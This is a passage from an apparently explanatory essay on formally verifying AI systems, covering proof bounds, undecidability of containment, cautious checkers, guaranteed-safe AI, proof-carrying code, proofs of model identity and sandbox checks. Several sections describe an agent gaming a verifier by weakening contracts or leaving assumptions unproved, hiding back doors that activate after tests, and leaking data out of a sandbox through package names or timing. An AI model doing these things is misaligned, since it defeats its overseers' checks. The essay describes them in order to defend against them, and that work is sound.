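| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9 |

The explanation made the proofs much shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee depended on how faithful the explanation was to the model. For example, some proofs treated the pattern of weights as a single trend, and these generally guaranteed more about models that followed the trend more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is.

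The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. A proof has to allow for the errors from this part combining in the worst possible way, so the error bound grows with every layer. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers, the proof must allow for an error of 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues found that one such worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

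Later work has made the approach more general but hasn't removed this obstacle. Researchers had to write each early proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder variant that uses one set of features for many layers. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

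Even a successful proof of this kind would be of limited use in an audit. A guarantee of 95 percent accuracy does not identify which inputs make up the other 5 percent, and those could include inputs that trigger a back door.

### No algorithm can judge every program

Some limits don't depend on size. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a procedure, Harm, that can take any program and any input and correctly decide whether running the program will harm people. They show that it can't exist. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

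1. Run T on I.
2. Harm somebody.

The new program reaches the second step only if T finishes. Harm could therefore decide, for every T and I, whether T finishes on I. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument from harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same construction, except that the second step imitates a program that has the property.

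Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. They assume such a system could run any program on any input. They define containment strictly, as stopping the system whenever it would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise. A sealed box that blocks every action would protect people but would not meet this definition, because it would block harmless actions too.

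In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argued that engineers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

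The first reply is correct and is enough to defend formal verification. The second is less helpful for the shop, because the shop's agent writes and runs programs. One pass through the agent's network always finishes, so Turing's result is no obstacle to verifying that pass, but the code the agent writes may run forever.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building guarantees into the system's architecture, including one that it always stops after finitely many steps. This would remove one source of undecidability, but a program that always stops can still do harm first, such as deleting a shop's database.

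### What a cautious checker can guarantee

Alfonseca and colleagues expect any practical checker to have some error rate, however small. But a checker can avoid approving unsafe programs if it refuses every program it can't prove safe, although it will then refuse some safe programs too.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks whether a checker could confirm every program that obeys a rule, or every program that breaks it, using evidence that a machine can verify in finite time.

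| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every safe program? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by watching | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over T steps | Yes | Yes, but the check can take about T steps |

One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote.

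A time limit makes every case decidable, but no check can be both fast and always right. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker can avoid a wrong answer only by taking so long that the program runs out of time, and running the program in a sandbox would take no longer.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the programs whose safety he could determine, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. This suggests that programs rarely pass such a test and later become unsafe unless somebody designs them to. The result is much less reassuring about an agent that hides a back door, since it could delay the harmful action until after any test.

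Cautious checkers are already in everyday use. Linux lets users add small programs to its core through a technology called eBPF, which includes a verifier that admits only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running the program. Both methods reject some harmless programs.

The shop can reduce such rejections by choosing rules that a program can be seen to satisfy. A short record of a run can show that the program called the audit log before its first write to the database, but no finite amount of evidence can show that it never misuses customer data. The audit log rule is weaker, so the shop has to decide whether it prevents enough of the harm.

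### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, has three components besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't

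"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. The paper ranks specifications separately, from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in any situation. Most engineers who write specifications today work around level 3 of that scale, with limited properties that are fairly easy to express.

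The world model can be deliberately cautious rather than exact. It can allow for events that will never happen, as long as it includes every event that could. Suppose a delivery robot must not hit pedestrians. Its developer can't predict where each person will walk, but she can let the modelled pedestrians move in any direction at up to ten metres a second and prove that the robot always stops in time. The proof then covers anyone who moves no faster than that. The drawback is that the robot may hardly move in a crowd.

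The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37 percent.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. His example is a machine that makes DNA only after proving that the DNA is safe for humans. He thinks biologists are very far from knowing enough about the human body to write the world model this proof needs.

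The comments on the blog post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* contain a sharper example from software, where the surroundings are at least digital. A programmer can prove that her code never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the code never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to describe every system the code might contact, including its bugs.

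Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the same discussion that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved. He wants to prove that the server resists attack, so that nobody has to prove every visiting program harmless. This is a good answer for new infrastructure, but he concedes that it leaves older servers exposed. It also doesn't help with harm that bypasses the protected systems.

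A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to expect useful cautious models of this kind, and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. The second point is mistaken because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when events differ from what that model predicts.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models with two arguments. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and useful to an auditor. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a proof of safety has to cover every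 such route.

### Checking a result without trusting its author

Proof works best when a machine can check the output itself. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean.

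Readers can trust this result without relying on the model's chain of thought, because Lean checks only the steps of the proof. The outcome would be the same whether the model found the proof by insight or by trial and error, and even if it described its method falsely.

People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. For instance, if the definition of running time left out some of the work, a valid proof could establish something much less interesting. They also rely on Lean's proof checker, though it is far smaller than a language model and independent checkers can repeat its checks.

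The refutation also removes a reason to expect that verifying neural networks takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis applied to verification because a tool that could verify every network could also solve 3-SAT, and one benchmark in the verifiers' competition turns 3-SAT problems into small networks. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow for a network of useful size.

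### Software that comes with a proof

The same approach works for code. An untrusted AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a small trusted checker accepts the program only if the proof is valid. Omohundro calls this a very important pattern. People can write such proofs, but the work is so laborious that they usually do it only when the stakes are high. Omohundro expected AI to make it fast and cheap, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that finding the proof will often no longer be the hard part.

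Suppose the shop's code uses contracts, which state what each function requires from the code that calls it and what the function guarantees. The patched function requires 0 ≤ start ≤ total and size ≥ 1. It guarantees the three properties that the programmer proved by hand, including that the page never reads past the last order.

The checker verifies the promise once. Then it looks at every place that calls the function and checks that the requirement holds there. It fails for the code that reads the page number from the address bar, where "page 9" can make `start` larger than `total`. The checker rejects the program and identifies the call. The agent can repair it by adding one line before the call:

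`start = min(start, total)`

Page 9 now shows an empty list. The programmer's earlier proof left this case out, and she had to notice the gap herself, but the checker finds it when she uses contracts.

An agent under pressure to pass the check could also delete promises from the contract until a useless patch such as `end = start` passes. Many proof languages let a programmer assume a statement and prove it later, and an agent could exploit this by never proving it. The shop should therefore keep the contracts where the agent can't edit them and reject any proof that contains unproved assumptions.

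A contract can exclude some back doors. If it requires the function that loads orders to return only those of the logged-in customer, no secret password in that function can reveal anyone else's. To exclude all back doors, the shop would need a complete specification of what its software may do, and writing one could take longer than reviewing the patches.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He expects that machine learning will remain better than explicit programs at some tasks and that developers will want to use it for them.

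Some of the verification tools were themselves built with AI. Two developers built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it in the main track, which is an excellent test record but doesn't prove that Vibecheck is correct.

### Proving which model produced an output

The shop rents its agent, so it can't see which model handles its requests. The provider might switch to a cheaper model at busy times or update the model without notice. An audit of one version would then be poor evidence about the one that wrote the patch.

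The provider can use cryptography to prove which model it ran. It first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights, and can't later find different weights that match the code. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. The shop can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so a provider might do so only for disputed outputs.

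Spot checks require less computation. An auditor with access to the approved model reruns a random sample of requests with the same settings and random choices. If the provider used another model for 5 percent of requests, and rerunning any of them would reveal the substitution, a sample of 100 would have only a 0.6 percent chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Different chips may round numbers differently, as the organisers of the verifiers' competition found, so the auditor has to allow small discrepancies, but allowing larger ones could let a slightly altered model pass.

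A third option is hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded. This adds little computation, but the shop has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the signing key.

All three methods identify the model but do not show that it is safe. They may also leave the input unverified. A provider could add a hidden instruction, and the proof would still be valid unless it covered the full input. The proof would also still be valid if a filter changed the model's answer afterwards, unless it covered that step too.

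### Checking that a sandbox is sealed

A computer network has a finite number of machines and permitted connections, so an auditor can check every route out of a sandbox. She draws each machine as a point and each permitted connection as an arrow, then follows the arrows from the sandbox until she finds no new machines. If she hasn't reached the internet, the diagram contains no route to it from the sandbox.

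Suppose the shop's sandbox may connect only to an internal server that stores software packages. If that server fetches missing packages from the public internet, the sandbox has an indirect route to the internet, though neither connection looks alarming alone. An agent could send data out by requesting a package whose name contains the data. The shop can close this route by loading the packages onto the server in advance and blocking its outside connection.

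The check covers the plan, but the running system may differ from it, as it did in the misconfigured tests that Anthropic investigated. So immediately before each test, the auditor should also try to connect from inside the sandbox to an outside machine of her own. A successful connection proves that the sandbox is open, but a failed one rules out only the route she tried, so she still needs to check the plan.

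Both checks assume that the software separating the sandbox from its host works correctly. Engineers can prove many properties of such software, and CSER cites a verified operating system as a success in this field. Such a proof still depends on the hardware behaving as specified.

Information leaks are harder to rule out than connections. Pérez-Acle defines a program as keeping a secret if it publishes the same outputs in the same order whatever the secret is. His definition ignores timing, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal the secret by pausing for one second or two, depending on the secret. The shop could prevent this by releasing all output at fixed times.

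A sealed sandbox prevents the agent from attacking anyone directly while it works, but the patch must still leave the sandbox, and it can contain a back door. Once the shop merges the patch, the code runs on the live site with access to real customers' data.
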